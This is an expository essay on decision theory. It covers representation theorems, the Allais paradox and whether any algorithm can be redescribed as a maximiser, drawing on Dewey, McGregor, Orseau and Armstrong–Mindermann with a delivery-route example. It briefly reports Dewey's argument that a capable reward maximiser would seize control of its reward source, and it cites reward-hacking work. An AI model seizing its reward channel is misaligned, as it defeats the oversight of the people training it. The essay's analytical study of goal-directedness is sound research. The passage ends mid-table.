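Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. But they prefer L3 to L4, because they may well get nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth one more losing ticket.

Set u($0) = 0. Preferring L2 to L1 means that

u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400),

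and so 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means that 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400). No utilities satisfy both inequalities. Tickets 35–100 give the same prize within each pair, and without them L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. We could restore expected utility by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a separate outcome, but relabelling outcomes this freely would weaken independence as a test, just as relabelling routes weakened α and β.

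A program can violate independence and still maximise a score. Suppose it scores each lottery over euros by its mean minus its variance. A guaranteed €10 scores 10 and a guaranteed €0 scores 0. An even chance of €10 or nothing has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20. The program therefore prefers €10 to nothing, but prefers nothing to the even chance. Any expected utility function with u(€10) above u(€0) would score the even chance halfway between the two guaranteed amounts.

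This ranking is complete and transitive, and it is continuous because the score changes smoothly with the probabilities. For a random payoff X, the score is the mean of X − X², which is an ordinary expected utility, plus the square of the mean of X. That square depends on the whole lottery, so we can't calculate it by averaging a number attached to each outcome, as expected utility requires.

Turning down a free chance of money looks like a plain mistake, but a score can violate independence without making it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes one such score, rank-dependent utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. If r(q) = q, the result is expected utility. If r(q) = q^1.2 and utility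 is measured in dollars, L1 scores about 2,398 and L2 scores 2,400, while L3 scores about 661 and L4 about 658, so the agent prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as Allais described. Because r increases with q, raising the chance of reaching some sum without lowering the chance of reaching any other always raises the score.

Being an optimiser is therefore a weaker property than being an expected utility maximiser. The choosers in Allais's example can be consistent, prefer more money to less and maximise a definite number, so anyone who wants to rule them out has to defend the independence axiom.

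### When the probabilities come from preferences too

The probabilities in every lottery so far have been given, but a delivery program that has to allow for fog may have no probability for it. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as foggy or clear, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. With two states and three outcomes there are nine acts, and the program must rank them all.

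Preferences between bets show which events the program treats as more likely. If it would rather get a bonus when there is fog than get the same bonus when a coin lands heads, it treats fog as more likely than heads. Using more tosses lets us measure its probability of fog more precisely. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and we can check that the program is indifferent between bets on any two of them. If it prefers betting on fog to betting on 300 of the sequences, but prefers betting on 310 of them to betting on fog, its probability of fog is between about 0.293 and 0.303.

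Savage's axioms make this procedure work. The program must have a complete ranking of acts and must not be indifferent between all of them. Under the sure-thing principle, which corresponds to independence, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that outcome must not affect how the two acts are ranked. Outcomes must have the same ranking in every state the program treats as possible, and changing the prize must not change which event the program prefers to bet on. Finally, it must be possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome on any one part never reverses a strict preference. Any ranking that satisfies these axioms maximises expected utility for exactly one probability function, with utilities that are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

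The required list of acts is awkward because it includes impossible ones. If one outcome is "the van arrives late because of fog", some act must produce that outcome in clear weather, and the program has to rank that act too. The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the choice of act doesn't affect which state occurs. That condition fails if the states are "B jams" and "B flows" and sending ten vans down B makes a jam more likely.

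Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids both problems by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

Des(p) = the sum of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p).

Suppose sending a van by B gives a 25% chance of a jam, which has desirability 2, and a 75% chance of a clear run, which has desirability 10. Sending the van by B then has desirability 8. The 25% already accounts for the van's own effect on traffic.

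Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. The theorem requires completeness, transitivity, continuity, propositions that can always be divided further, and two new conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "p or q" to rank between p and q when they can't both be true. We can test whether two equally good propositions p and q are equally likely by checking whether "p or r" is as good as "q or r" for some better or worse r. Impartiality requires the answer to be the same for every such r. Jeffrey admitted that this "axiom is there because we need it".

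The Jeffrey–Bolker representation is less unique than Savage's. Here are two descriptions of the same preferences about whether a van will be on time:

| | P(on time) | Des(on time) | P(late) | Des(late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Description 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | −2 |

Description 1 becomes description 2 if we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + d/2, where d is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The new desirability, d/(1 + d/2), increases with d, so the propositions keep the same ranking. But one description makes punctuality and lateness equally likely, while the other makes punctuality three times as likely as lateness. Such conversions are impossible only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory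 is right to allow this, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes.

### Rival representations

Savage's probability function is unique only among functions that obey the laws of probability, and only if the program combines probabilities with utilities by taking expectations. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break those laws.

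Suppose the program gives fog a probability of 0.3 and clear weather 0.7. Zynda's example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so fog gets 3.7, clear weather gets 7.3 and a certainty gets 10. The first two numbers no longer add up to the third. But if we also change the scoring rule, so that each outcome contributes its utility times the new number, minus its utility, then every act scores nine times its expected utility and the ranking stays the same.

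Meacham and Weisberg use a stranger function, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a probability of 0 into −1, 1/2 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. More likely events still get higher numbers, so a chooser who bets on the event with the higher number makes the same bets as before. They conclude that the theorem can't show what a chooser believes, or that anyone's beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Like Holmes after the blow to the head, a chooser can have preferences that satisfy the axioms but don't match the chooser's beliefs and desires.

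To fill the gap, we would have to assume that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the chooser's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is either unsupported or trivial. If it is a claim about psychology, it concerns people who satisfy the axioms perfectly, and nobody has observed any. Real people make Allais's choices, or drive across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer. If it is a definition of belief and desire, everyone who has beliefs and desires in that sense already maximises expected utility, so advising them to do so is empty.

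One response is to keep only what the rival descriptions share. Zynda suggests that comparisons such as "fog is less likely than clear weather" are real but the numbers are not, and Stefánsson (2016) defends a similar view in *What Is 'Real' in Probabilism?*. Meacham and Weisberg object that we also need to say that one thing is much more likely than another. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, answers that at least some versions of the view can explain what it means to be twice as confident in one thing as in another. For example, A is twice as likely as B if A divides into two parts, each as likely as B.

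A better reply is that many of the supposed rivals are the same description in different notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares belief with length. We usually measure length so that the lengths of two parts add up to the length of the whole, but we could replace every length x with 10ˣ and multiply instead. Physical laws that mention length would look different but describe the same springs and rods. Similarly, one delivery program could store 0.3 for fog and another 3.7, each with a decision rule to match, and they would differ only in notation, as measurements in metres and inches do. The same reply applies to Meacham and Weisberg's function, provided we allow infinity as the number for certainty.

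The paper's test is whether we can convert one theory into the other, without changing any preferences, by applying one fixed rule to the belief numbers and another to the utility numbers. Zynda's example passes. But suppose a new description raises the probability of fog from 0.3 to 0.6, halves every utility in fog and multiplies every utility in clear weather by 1.75. Each probability times its utility stays the same, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, so acts keep their ranking. This description fails the test because no fixed rule for utilities can turn 1 into 0.5 in fog and 1.75 in clear weather. But Savage's axioms allow it, because they require outcomes to have the same order in fog as in clear weather, but don't require them to matter equally in both.

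This rival description differs even on which weather is more likely, so keeping only the comparisons of likelihood doesn't help. Rank-dependent utility provides another rival description. A program might give fog a degree of belief of about 0.55, the square root of 0.3, and then square all its degrees of belief as a form of caution when calculating a score. It would make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser that gives fog a probability of 0.3. To find out which description is true of a program, we need evidence other than its preferences, such as its code or how its stored numbers change when it receives a new forecast.

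*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* instead takes probabilities and utilities as given and justifies a version of expected value reasoning from dominance, the principle that an option is better if it does better however things turn out. This removes the need to recover beliefs from preferences, but the argument only applies to a system that already has probabilities and utilities.

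## Can every algorithm be redescribed as a maximiser after the fact?

The theorems so far start from a ranking or a record of choices and give conditions under which some objective fits it. Some programs fail those conditions. A program whose choices form a cycle has no utility function over routes, and a program that scores lotteries by their mean minus their variance has no expected utility function over euros. But if we are free to choose any objective, we can always write down what a program does and then design an objective on which exactly that behaviour scores highest.

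### Scoring a program by its own output

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compared designs for extremely intelligent machines. A reward maximiser acts to increase the rewards that its environment sends it, and Dewey argued that a sufficiently intelligent one would take control of whatever sends them. Dewey's alternative applies a utility function to the agent's whole history instead. In a draft of the paper, Dewey remarks that it would be convenient to find a typical pattern of behaviour for these agents too, but that there can't be one, because every agent fits the description. The proof is a single utility function:

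u(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one that the agent's own program gives at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises u has to do what the program does at every step, since one different action leaves it with 0.

For the delivery program with a table of routes, a day on which every van takes the listed route has a utility of 1, and any other day has a utility of 0. The routes don't have to be fast or cheap. If the engineer had filled in the table by rolling dice, or listed the most expensive route in every row, the program would still maximise a utility function.

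Even someone who makes Allais's choices maximises expected utility over histories, if every history in which they take L2 rather than L1 and L3 rather than L4 has utility 1 and all others have utility 0. Their choices then give them a utility of 1, the maximum, whichever ticket comes up. This doesn't contradict the proof that no utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 fit these choices, because utilities now belong to whole histories, including the choices, rather than to prizes alone.

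Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses a utility function that scores each step separately, giving an action 1 if the policy would take it after the history so far and 0 if not. He was answering the argument that a highly capable AI system must look like an expected utility maximiser and must therefore pursue a goal. A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function of this sort, so describing a system as a maximiser doesn't show that it has a goal.

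Adding up the scores can go wrong if actions affect the number of steps. Suppose a program first decides whether to open the depot and then, if the depot is open, dispatches two vans. Its policy is to keep the depot closed, which ends the day, but to send both vans by route B if the depot is open.

| Behaviour | Sum of the scores | Sum if a deviation forfeits all later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the depot closed | 1 | 1 |
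| Open it, then send both vans by B | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the step scores are simply added up, a maximiser would deviate from the policy once to gain two later steps that follow it. Scoring every step after the first deviation as 0 prevents this. The problem doesn't arise if all histories have the same number of steps, because the policy already earns the highest possible score at every step. Dewey's function avoids it by scoring the whole history at once. Penalties would also work. If a matching action scores 0 and any other action scores −1, then keeping the depot closed scores 0 and opening it scores −1.

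*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a similar result for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In any such environment, every policy is optimal for some reward function. This holds even for random policies, because the reward function can penalise just the actions that the policy never takes. A program that tosses a coin between routes A and B is then optimal, but so are programs that always take A or always take B. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, is the only optimal policy under such a reward function.

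### Inventing the environment as well

In these constructions, the observer chooses only the objective. McGregor and colleagues also let the observer choose the environment. Their model couples a policy, which takes in observations and outputs actions, to an environment, which does the reverse. At each step, the environment also outputs a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the policy never receives. Both systems can be random, and both can depend on all past actions and observations.

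As before, a policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy is more likely to succeed there at least once.

McGregor and colleagues point out that every system is optimal for some environment, though the interpretation may be trivial. For example, in an environment they call "doom", success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of 0 there, so none does better than any other. A thermostat, a brick and a program that picks routes at random are all optimal for doom, so we learn nothing about a system by attributing this environment to it.

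A stricter requirement is that the policy be the only optimal one, so that anyone who knew the environment and the goal could work out what the system would do. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

A random policy can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin between A and B for the first van and makes no other random choices. Its success probability is halfway between those of two other programs, one that always starts with A and one that always starts with B. If those succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the coin-tossing program succeeds with probability 0.5. It ties with the other two if they are equally successful, but it can never beat both. The same argument applies to a program that makes many random choices, because we can pick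 one choice and shift its odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, which gives two programs whose average success probability is that of the original.

The proof shows that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some environment by constructing one where success becomes impossible after any deviation from the policy. Suppose each dispatch has a 1/2 chance of success if it and every earlier dispatch followed the delivery program's policy, and no chance otherwise. With no limit on the number of dispatches, the program eventually succeeds with probability 1. Suppose a rival program differs only on the second dispatch, and only after one particular pair of traffic reports. If the four possible reports are equally likely, this pair has a probability of 1/16. Half the time the first dispatch has already succeeded, so the rival fails with probability 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32. Any other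 deviation that can occur also lowers the probability of success.

This environment has two properties that McGregor and colleagues show are necessary whenever there is a choice of actions. While the policy is followed, every observation must remain possible, because otherwise the policy could do anything after an impossible observation without affecting its chances of success. It must also remain possible that no success has occurred yet, because later actions don't matter once success is certain.

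McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The policies that are uniquely optimal for some task have nothing in common except that they are deterministic, so we can't identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour. The environments that fit one policy can also be very different from each other. For example, a program that sends every van by route B could be optimal for prompt delivery in a city where B never jams, or for an environment where taking any other route permanently ruins its chances of success. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by contrast, leaves only the zero point and the unit of utility open.

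The observer can update an existing interpretation at each step instead of inventing a new one. If a policy is optimal for an environment, then after some actions and observations, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. To get this version, the observer applies Bayes' rule but also assumes that no success has occurred so far, even if one has.

Suppose the first dispatch succeeds nine times in ten. If it succeeds, only route A can bring a second success, and if it fails, only route B can bring a first one. The program can't tell which has happened. Taking A next gives the best chance of success on the second dispatch, but taking B raises the chance of at least one success overall from 90% to 100%. A program that maximises the chance of at least one success therefore behaves as if the first dispatch had failed. Alternatively, we could remove the repeat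 successes from the attributed environment, which changes no policy's chance of succeeding at least once, and the ordinary form of Bayes' rule would then be enough.

### The absent-minded driver

A random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. To get home, a driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but the exits look the same and the driver can't remember whether they've already passed one.

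Without memory, the driver has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always turning off means leaving the motorway too early, and never turning off means missing both exits. If the driver turns off with probability q at each exit, the probability of getting home is (1 − q) × q, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when q = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the driver's only optimal policy. A driver with memory would pass the first exit, take the second and always get home.

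The averaging argument fails here because the relevant mixtures need memory. To mix "always turn off" with "never turn off", the driver would have to toss one coin before setting out and remember the result at both exits. A driver who did this would never get home. Tossing a new coin at each exit is a different policy, and it is not an average of other memoryless policies. McGregor and colleagues show that if the permitted policies include all the deterministic ones, only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. That result doesn't apply to the driver, whose options don't include the deterministic policy "pass, then turn off".

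The driver's attributed environment can't be updated in the usual way either. After the driver passes the first exit, turning off at once is optimal in the updated environment, but the driver still tosses a coin. McGregor and colleagues also construct an example with a deterministic program. A machine with n memory states has to start with a special action and then keep copying its latest observation, which has n possible values. The best n-state machine for the whole task needs one of its states for the special action, so it can't copy all n values. After the first step, other n-state machines would do better on the rest of the task.

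### Redescribing the outcomes

We can also redescribe a program's choices by changing what we count as an outcome. Suppose a program takes route A when A and B are available, B when B and C are available, and C when A and C are available. No utility function over the three routes fits these choices. But one does fit if we count "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as separate outcomes, and do the same for the other routes.

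| Open routes | Outcome with utility 1 | Outcome with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A when B was available | B when A was available |
| B and C | B when C was available | C when B was available |
| A and C | C when A was available | A when C was available |

The cycle disappears because each of the six outcomes now belongs to only one pair, so the choices no longer form a chain.

However, the same redescription works for any choices. If a program picks one route from each of the three pairs, there are eight possible patterns, and six fit a ranking of A, B and C. If we redescribe the outcomes, all eight fit. For 20 routes there are 190 pairs and 2¹⁹⁰ patterns, of which fewer than one in 10³⁸ fit a ranking. We would therefore learn a great deal from finding that a program's choices among 20 routes fit a ranking, but nothing from finding that they fit after we have redescribed the outcomes.

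Sometimes the other options do matter. In one of Sen's examples, a guest takes an apple when the bowl contains two, but leaves it when it is the last one. These choices violate property α, because the guest picks the apple from the larger set and rejects it from the smaller one. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because that offer reveals something about the acquaintance. Sen also notes that going without food counts as fasting only if food is available; otherwise it is starving. In each case, a description that ignores the other options would leave out the chooser's reason.

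The philosopher John Broome has proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences aren't cyclic. Otherwise the two count as the same outcome, and his preferences are cyclic.

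This rule requires a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Some philosophers, following David Hume, hold that preferences can be inconsistent with each other but that no single preference is irrational. Broome argues that these philosophers can't use transitivity to criticise anyone, because a person with cyclic preferences can always claim to care about some difference between the outcomes. Maurice's choices can't show whether he cares about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, since he never gets to choose between them.

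For the courier program that always takes the second-best open route, we can avoid mentioning the other options at all. Rival couriers crowd the best open road. Suppose this adds 20 minutes to the journey, at one euro a minute. Here are the total costs of the open routes, including the delay:

| Open routes | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | The program takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | €34 | €49 | €45 | A |
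| A and B | €34 | €49 | closed | A |
| A and C | €54 | closed | €45 | C |
| B and C | closed | €49 | €45 | C |

The program takes the cheapest route every time. A score based on minutes and tolls can reproduce these choices, though no fixed score for A, B and C could. Timing the traffic would test this explanation. If crowding adds only two minutes, B costs €31 and is the cheapest route when all three are open, so the explanation is wrong. No measurement could show that the label "A when B was available" is wrong.

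### The same debate in ethics

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Philosophers "consequentialise" a rival moral theory by finding a ranking of outcomes on which the acts the theory requires always have the best outcome.

Suppose a theory forbids Ann from breaking a promise, even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If we rank outcomes with fewer broken promises higher, Ann should break hers. To match the theory, we can use a different ranking for each person, so that in Ann's ranking a promise broken by Ann is worse than two broken by others. The theory might also forbid Ann from breaking a promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, and then her ranking has to depend on the date as well.

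James Dreier and Douglas Portmore defend this approach, and Portmore holds that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Campbell Brown objects that if every theory counts as consequentialist, consequentialism has no content. Brown requires a single ranking for everyone, which excludes the theory about Ann. Theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, don't fit either, because a complete ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one top option.

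Two theories can also require Ann to do the same thing for different reasons. One might require her to keep her promise because she made it, and the other because keeping it leads to a better outcome. Similarly, we can ask whether an algorithm's objective helps produce its behaviour.

### Has the algorithm merely been copied into the utility function?

Dewey's utility function is defined from what the agent does, so to find out whether an action scores 1, we have to run the agent's program and compare the action with the program's output. By then we already know what the agent will do, so the score adds nothing.

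This is a fair objection to using the function as an explanation, but it doesn't refute the mathematical claim. We could build a machine that runs a copy of the delivery program, scores the route it picks as 1 and every other route as 0, and sends the van by the route that scores 1. This machine would behave exactly like the delivery program, and it would be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since it searches the options for the one that scores highest on an objective stored inside it. But the original program could be a table that does no searching.

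We can also recover the program from its utility function by trying each action until one scores 1. The shortest descriptions of the two therefore differ in length by at most a few lines of code. By contrast, the rule "minimise minutes plus tolls", together with the travel estimates, can replace a table with 1.4 million rows. This suggests that the rule captures something about how the table came about, while Dewey's function only restates the table.

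Redescribing an algorithm as a maximiser can still be useful. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which inputs a system can ignore and still make the same decisions. Some systems, such as a controller that scores its possible actions, already have utilities, but others, such as an image classifier, may only have outputs. Simas gives the classifier's actual output a utility of 1 and every other output a utility of 0, so the same definitions cover both kinds of system. For one classifier of handwritten digits, which divides each image into 16 blocks, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary to reproduce them on every possible input. These results concern the classifier's outputs, so they would be the same without the utilities.

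We also can't use Dewey's function to predict what a program will do in a situation we haven't seen. Suppose we have watched ten dispatches and want to predict the eleventh. One utility function of this sort assigns 1 to the ten routes we saw followed by route A, another to the same ten followed by route B, and a third to the same ten followed by route C. All three fit our observations, and we could pick the right one only if we already knew the program's next choice.

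The function is equally unhelpful when the program's usual choice is unavailable. If the program would have sent the next van by B but B is closed, A and C both score 0, so the function gives no reason to expect one over the other. The cost rule predicts A, because A costs €34 and C costs €45.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They doubt that it will often be useful to explain a system's behaviour by supposing it believes that any other behaviour would ruin its chances. Their framework identifies every environment for which a policy is optimal, but not which of them best explains the behaviour. To make useful predictions, we need to restrict the objectives and environments we may attribute to a system.

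An objective that predicts more can also be wrong. Suppose the toll on B doubles to €18, so that B costs €38 and A still costs €34. The cost rule predicts that the program will switch from B to A. The search version does switch once it has the new toll, but the table version keeps sending vans by B, as a utility function copied from the table predicts.

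## What makes the claim that a system is an optimiser testable?

To test whether a system is an optimiser, we have to limit the objectives, or the ways of pursuing them, narrowly enough to rule out some systems, and we have to do this before we look at the behaviour. Unlike the cost rule, Dewey's function can't turn out to be wrong about a program, because we copy it from whatever the program does.

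### Limiting what utility can depend on

We could let utility depend only on how things stand at a given moment, and not on the history that led there. Suppose a program pays €1 to move a van from the north depot to the east depot, €1 to move it from east to south, and €1 to move it back north. Let u(x, m) be the utility of having the van at depot x with €m left, and suppose more money is always better. If the firm starts with €10, the three payments imply

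u(north, 10) ≤ u(east, 9) ≤ u(south, 8) ≤ u(north, 7).

But €10 is better than €7 when the van is in the same place, so no such function exists. If utility could depend on the whole history, we could explain the program's choices by assigning higher utility to histories in which it sends vans on tours.

This limit also rules out some sensible goals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book in every one of the next thousand years. You can't tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier years may be missing or false. Adding a complete log of the past to each state would solve this, but states would then contain as much information as histories, and any behaviour would again fit some goal.

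Ngo objects more broadly that real systems don't come with a list of outcomes. When the van gets back to the north depot, it has less fuel, the clock shows a later time and the program's memory has three more entries. If we count these differences, the program never returns to the same state, so its choices never contradict each other. We usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. The axioms don't specify which differences to ignore. They also don't limit ties, so they allow a function that gives every state the same number, which makes every action optimal. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal consistency to predict how real systems behave.

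One reply is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless some process that designs or selects systems would distinguish them. If a robot twitches in a random pattern, no engineer cares whether it produced that pattern or another, so no utility function may favour the one it produced, and the robot fails the test. However, the result then depends on facts about engineers, which can't be derived from a theorem about preferences.

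John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asks for a "measuring stick" of utility, which is a resource that a system wants only as a means to other things. Money and energy are candidates. We can then infer what the system prefers from what it gives up, and look for waste. Suppose the delivery program chooses between a slow and a fast road in two districts:

| District | Slow road | Fast road | The program takes |
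|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 minutes, free | 20 minutes, €4 | Fast |
| South | 30 minutes, free | 20 minutes, €2 | Slow |

The program took 50 minutes and spent €4 in total. The opposite choices would have taken 50 minutes and cost €2. No objective that depends only on total time and total cost, and counts cheaper as better, can explain what the program did. We can see this without knowing what a minute is worth to the firm.

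The conclusion would be wrong if northern customers were more important to the firm, so we still need to know what counts as an outcome. We also need to know that the system values the resource. A stone never spends anything, so this test can't reveal any preferences in it. A bacterium may be a better subject, because it must use limited energy efficiently to survive. The comparison of the two districts only assumes that more money is better, so it would work even if each extra euro mattered less than the last. An extra euro usually does matter less to someone who already has many, which is why some people doubt that one resource could measure utility for every system.

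### Comparing the lengths of descriptions

A different approach allows any objective but gives less weight to complicated ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system's behaviour: from its physical workings, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this distinction into a calculation. A "device" description specifies how the system responds to its inputs, while an "agent" description specifies a goal and assumes the system pursues it with some rate of error.

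A falling stone is easy to describe as a device, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks strong moves even without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of the network than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device.

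In the general version, a description that is ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The observer starts with equal probabilities for "agent" and "device", calculates how likely each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent given the behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

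Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and the contents of the square ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The agent descriptions had only four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are −ln D and −ln G, so a lower score means a better prediction.

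| Path of the object | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, though 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then goes to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

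For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". The slow path to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the object that changed direction, the agent description had to allow occasional changes of goal, because without them it scored 92.14, worse than the device description.

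The random path gets a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but this figure only compares two descriptions that both fit the path poorly. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either.

The result also depends on which goals we allow. If "keep running in circles" were a fifth goal, the circling object would look much more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict a laptop best by imagining that it wants things, but this is more because of their ignorance than because of how the laptop works. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method had only been tried in small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments, using a policy's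 internal workings as well as its behaviour.

Measuring length alone also limits the advantage an agent description can have. Adding a planner's code turns any agent description into a device description, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that code, however much behaviour we observe. Penalising computing time as well weakens this limit, because running the planner takes time. But if agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on the length of the goal.

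### Goals and mistakes

The agent descriptions in the grid experiment assume that errors are random. People and programs also make systematic errors, and when they do, a short description may not reveal the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the biases.

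Suppose the delivery program tries to minimise cost but gives too much weight to yesterday's jams. All of these pairs produce exactly its behaviour:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Lower cost is better | Maximises reward, but gives too much weight to yesterday's jams |
| Higher cost is better | Minimises reward, but gives too much weight to yesterday's jams |
| Every action gets 0 | Ignores the reward and follows the program's policy |
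| The program's action gets 1, others 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The program's action gets −1, others 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. More observation doesn't help, because all five planner-reward pairs give the same predictions in every situation. They would still fit if we knew the entire policy.

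We can't rely on the sensible pair being the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given any pair that fits, we can run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three pairs. Those three are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. We can turn the first pair into the second just by reversing two signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the program is trying to save money or to waste it.

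These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. For any fixed behaviour, someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is usually much longer than the last three. A sensible account of a person has to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of Allais's choices were rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

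People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. We need such assumptions to identify a program's goal too. For example, we might assume that the program's errors are random, or that it doesn't systematically do the opposite of what its goal requires. The claim "this program minimises cost, with random errors in 5% of its choices" is testable, but "this program minimises cost, with some biases" isn't until we say which biases we allow.

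### Measuring how much a goal helps us predict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal. For each possible level of success, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids building in assumptions about how the system works. They then find which policy best predicts the system's actions and compare its predictions with random guesses.

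For a single decision with n possible actions, the measure is

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln p(a) − ln(1/n).

Here a is the action the system takes, and p(a) is the probability that the predicting policy gives it. That probability is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility. With β = 0 the policy gives every action the same probability, and as β rises it puts more of the probability on the actions with the highest expected utility.

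In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, which means that e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2. The average of ln p(a) is then

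0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The same calculation works for other mice, and for a goal that depends on where the mouse ends up instead of on the cheese.

| Behaviour | Score for the cheese | Score for the final position |
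|---|---|---|
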